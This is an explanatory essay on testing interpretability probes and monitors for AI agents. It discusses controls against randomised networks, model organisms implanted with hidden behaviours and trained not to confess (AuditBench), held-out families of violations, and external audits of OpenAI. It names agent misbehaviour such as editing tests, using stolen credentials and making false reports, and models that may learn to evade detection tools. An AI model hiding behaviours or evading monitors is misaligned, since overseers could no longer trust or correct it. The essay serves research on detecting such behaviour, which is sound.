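A developer has to test a tool before anything goes wrong, because the model may be out of reach afterwards, as it was after the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers have not agreed on a procedure, though Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims. Most of the requirements come from ways tools have already failed. Suppose a developer is training a new coding agent and has built a probe to detect when the agent knowingly breaks a rule.

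### Controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan measures so many places that a few will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. An explanation of a neural network is an estimate from limited data, so it needs a margin of error and a test against alternatives, like any other statistical claim. The simplest alternative is a network of the same design with random weights, which has learned nothing.

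To run the test, researchers apply the same method to the real network and to B randomised ones, and count the number k of randomised networks that score at least as well as the real one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual limit of 0.05.

In BERT, an early language model, probes on every layer separated positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. As with sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, the probes could pick up words in the input, such as "awful". Some findings survive comparison with randomised models. In a small Pythia model, a probe placed before the first layer predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names with an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about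 0.38 after random layers, while probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random ones.

How much a failure matters depends on what the tool is claimed to detect. A misuse probe that worked equally well on a randomised model could still be useful, because the request is in the text. For the coding agent, the same result would mean that the probe responds to the task or the agent's words rather than to the agent's recognition that it is breaking a rule.

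The developer can test its procedure, rather than the network, by randomly reassigning the labels "broke a rule" and "followed the rules". A sound procedure should then score about 50%. Suppose the developer trains a probe at each of 60 layers, tests them all on the same 100 cases and reports the highest accuracy. Chance typically shifts each probe's accuracy by about 5 points, so the best of 60 independent probes would reach about 62% on meaningless labels. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, and the developer could measure it by running the same procedure on shuffled labels.

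Neither control detects a confound, such as the difficulty of the tasks on which agents cheat. To rule out difficulty, the developer also has to compare runs in which the agent broke the rule with runs of the same task in which it didn't.

Claims about causes need a further check, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, each copy a warning signal, and either is enough to make the agent stop. An explanation that uses only A predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, and so does one that uses only B. A researcher who switched off A alone would see no change and might conclude that A does nothing. Switching on A alone when there is no warning would make the agent stop, which would show that A has an effect and rule out the explanation that uses only B. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish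 between the competing explanations.

These controls take little compute, because neither shuffling labels nor randomising some of the model's layers requires retraining it. *Dead Salmons* calls beating a random network a low bar, and exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

### Ground truth from implanted faults

The developer now needs test cases where the right answer is known. A researcher can make one by training a fault into a model, which is then called a model organism. The researcher then at least knows what the tools should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for implanting faults, which is that the ground truth about natural misalignment is often unknown and confounds are hard to control.

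*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a large collection of models with implanted hidden behaviours. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, sometimes with an extra tool. The table shows how much tools that read or change activations raised or lowered the investigator's success rate on average.

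| Behaviour implanted with | Training against confessing | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of not confessing | +0.9 points |
| Documents | The same, plus a penalty for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | The same, plus a penalty for confessing | −3.8 points |

The tools would seem helpful to a developer who tested only on the first kind of model and harmful to one who tested only on the last. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind has faults most like those of future models, so they recommend testing on many.

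Many implanted faults are probably unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. The differences in their activations revealed the purpose of the extra training, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and aims, so it would probably leave much weaker traces.

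*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the training method matters when the resulting behaviour is about equally strong. The team used seven methods to teach small models three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, helped an investigator identify the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure fell to 16.3% when a fresh model learned the quirk only by imitating one of these models. It was 10.8% when the team added the quirk during one of the model's normal training stages, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the percentages won't carry over to a current model. The variation between methods matters more, because a developer can't choose how a natural fault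 arises.

Implanted faults can also be too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that narrow training damages models. One published organism, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. The logit lens is a method that converts activations from the middle of a model directly into likely next words. Across 19 of the Lottery models, it worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on a healthy one. Because the bias can go either way, adding a fixed margin to the results can't correct for it.

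Some model organisms may not have the fault they are labelled as having. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its labelled behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. A tool that found nothing in the other six might have been right, or at least less wrong than its score suggested.

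For the coding agent, the developer should implant rule-breaking in several ways, confirm that each version breaks the rules but otherwise behaves normally, and report recall separately for each method. If a tool misses the fault in one of five versions, it has a known weakness. Finding the fault in all five would be a useful result, but it wouldn't show that the tool can find a natural fault.

### Natural faults and checkable tasks

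Faults from real training runs avoid this problem, but they are scarce. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed new failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Such cases are the most realistic a developer can get, but tests built from them will be weighted towards failures that people noticed.

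Suppose reviewers find 40 natural violations by reading transcripts, and the probe flags 20 of them. Its recall on these cases is 50%. That is a fair estimate of its recall on all violations only if the probe is no better at detecting the violations reviewers notice than the ones they miss. If blatant violations are easier for both the probe and the reviewers to detect, the probe's recall on all violations is below 50%.

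Tasks with checkable outcomes provide far more cases. A program passes or fails its tests, and a log shows whether an agent edited a forbidden file. But an outcome doesn't show what the model thought. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write programs and then judge them with a "yes" or "no". They distinguished whether the program was correct from whether the model's verdict on it was correct. The two differ when a model correctly rejects its own faulty program, so a probe trained to predict one may be useless for predicting the other.

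Their results also show how a shortcut can inflate a score. When they applied predictors of program correctness to a new programming language, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81 over all programs, but between 0.58 and 0.64 when they compared only different programs for the same problem. Much of the apparent skill came from detecting which problems the model tends to fail. The coding agent's probe could similarly be detecting tasks that tempt agents to cheat, and would then be a poor guide to whether the agent had cheated on a particular run.

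### Holding out whole families of scenarios

A random split into training and test sets doesn't test a probe on anything new if both sets contain slight variations of the same scenario. Campos and colleagues put every program for a given problem in the same set. They also tested probes across languages and between LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use existing software libraries. They chose each probe's layer without looking at the new data.

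The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict on its own program was correct. "Confidence" is the probability the model gave to its answer. The "causal probe" uses only six directions, which the researchers chose because copying them from one input to another transferred the verdict.

| Signal | Same language | New language | Same benchmark (puzzles) | From puzzles to practical tasks |
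|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Causal probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Both probes beat confidence on familiar data, but they were slightly worse than guessing on the practical tasks, and the developer would have done better without them. Part of the drop is due to the tasks themselves, since even a probe trained on them reached only 0.64.

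The causal probe held up better when the language changed, which supports testing whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. But it had no consistent advantage on the second model, gpt-oss-20b. In some of that model's layers, copying the directions transferred the verdict more than 90% of the time, yet reading them was no better than reading random directions at predicting whether the verdict was right. So evidence that a direction controls an answer can't replace a test on new data.

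For the coding agent, the developer could divide violations into families, such as editing tests, using stolen credentials, deleting files and making false reports. It would train the probe on all but one family, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each family. It would need to set the cut-off without examples from the family under test, because it won't have examples of the next new kind of violation either. An average over families can hide a complete failure on one, so the developer should report the worst result too. Even if the probe works on all ten of ten held-out families, it could still fail on as many as 26% of such families, and that assumes the ten are a fair sample.

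The tests should include long agent transcripts. The failures OpenAI found came from a model that worked for long periods, and its persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted. Probes can also fail just because a transcript is long, as Google's early misuse probes did.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation for why tools fail on new data. A model's activations vary mainly along a limited set of directions, and a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary to fit them. New material, such as text in another language, makes the activations vary along different directions, so the dictionary misses part of what the model is using. The researchers can rotate the dictionary to fit the new activations without labels, but they acknowledge that a feature may change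 meaning as a result. A developer who repairs a tool this way therefore has to validate it again.

Further training changes the model, and Anthropic found that the same feature could affect Claude's behaviour differently at different stages of training. The developer therefore needs to repeat the tests after each major stage, especially on the finished model. The base model also matters, because Szablewski and colleagues found that changing it sometimes changed which training methods produced the most easily detected quirks. The developer must also test the tool on models whose training could have taught them to evade it.

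### How many independent cases there are

Suppose the probe catches all 300 violations in the final test. If the cases were independent, its miss rate would be at most about 1% by the rule of three. But test writers usually produce cases by varying a few templates. If the 300 cases were 15 variations each of 20 templates, they would provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

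design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes from the same template. ρ is 0 if outcomes from the same template are no more alike than outcomes from different templates, and 1 if the probe always catches or misses all of a template's variations together. With 15 cases per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2. The 300 cases are equivalent to about 300 / 5.2 = 58 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 5%.

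| Templates | Cases per template | Total cases | Effective cases | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 58 | 5.2% |
| 20 | 150 | 3,000 | 66 | 4.6% |

Writing ten times as many variations of each template hardly helps, because with 20 templates and this correlation, the effective number of cases can never exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67. To get the limit down to 1% with 15 cases per template, the developer would need 104 templates. A language model can reword a scenario thousands of times in an afternoon, so a large number of test cases may come from only a few distinct scenarios.

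Correlation within templates weakens the evidence because a test can leave out the difficult templates entirely. Suppose the probe misses a third of the time on 14% of all possible templates and never misses on the others. Its overall miss rate is 4.7%, and the correlation within templates is about 0.3. There is still a 5% chance that a test with 20 templates includes none of the difficult ones, and the probe then gets a perfect score. Other patterns of misses with the same correlation would reduce the upper limit on the miss rate, so the design effect is an approximation that tends to be cautious.

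The developer can't estimate the correlation from a test that has no misses. Campos and colleagues measured their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole problems at random and recalculating the scores, which works well when there are some errors. If there are no misses, every redrawn sample also has none, and the method would wrongly suggest that the miss rate is exactly zero. The developer would have to estimate the correlation from an earlier version's errors or assume that it is high.

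### Beating the best text monitor

A probe can pass all of these tests and still not be worth having if a monitor that reads only text does as well for the same money. In AuditBench, one set of models was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary conversation, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with a black-box tool that makes the model continue many different prepared openings.

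Over all 56 models, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. No tool that used the models' internals did as well. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on these. A tool therefore has to be judged by what its users conclude with it, not only by whether its output contains the right clue.

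AuditBench limited how much the investigator could write but didn't count the compute the tools used, so its comparison wasn't matched on compute. Matching compute can change which baseline a tool should be compared with. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing 100 activations from a 5,000-token transcript takes about as much compute as having a model of the same size read the transcript ten times, perhaps with a different question each time. A probe uses almost no compute, so the developer should compare a text monitor alone with the same monitor plus the probe, at the same false positive rate.

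The developer should write down the cut-off, the layer, the test cases and the pass mark before running the final test. For the coding agent, the pass mark might be at least 90% recall on every held-out family at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a stated number of violations caught that the text monitor misses. The developer should also write down what will happen if the probe fails. Otherwise it will be strongly tempted to decide afterwards that the failed family was unrealistic or that a slightly lower cut-off is fine.

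The screening of the AuditBench models shows the value of registering criteria in advance. The researchers had registered their two criteria, so readers know that failures of their method weren't the reason they dropped six models. The method, which further trains a limited number of the model's parameters to bring out hidden behaviour, then worked on all seven remaining models, though a sample that small is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 35%.

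### Who could check

A developer that builds a tool, tests it and benefits from a good result has an incentive to be lenient. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the AI research lab Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Validation requires this kind of access, but the details differ a lot between the four assessors.

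| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analysing model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings to be published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
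| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |

Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about that evaluation.

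It is also much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this criticism is consistent with the published terms.

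Goodfire is the most relevant assessor for interpretability, since it will work directly with the internals of OpenAI's models. It is also the least suited to judging whether interpretability tools are reliable, because it sells them and its main audience is the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. METR's search for failures that existing monitors missed could be more useful for validation, since it might produce naturally occurring cases for measuring a tool's recall. None of the four published tasks measures how often a tool that reads activations is wrong.

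Most outsiders have only the developers' reports. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because they depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The reviewers found similar practices at the other two companies, and credit Anthropic with saying more than those companies do about how its models compare with rivals. They also criticise the card for reporting declines in safety under a reassuring headline.

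Those benchmark results concern behaviour, which outsiders can at least partly test by using the public model. They can't read a closed model's activations, so they can't check a claim such as Anthropic's 43% figure for test awareness. But an assessor could measure a probe's error rates without holding the model's weights. The assessor would write the scenarios, and the developer would run the model on them and hand over the transcripts with a sealed file of the probe's scores. The assessor would label the transcripts before opening the file. This would need much less access than Altman promised, but the assessor would need the right to publish the result whatever it was.
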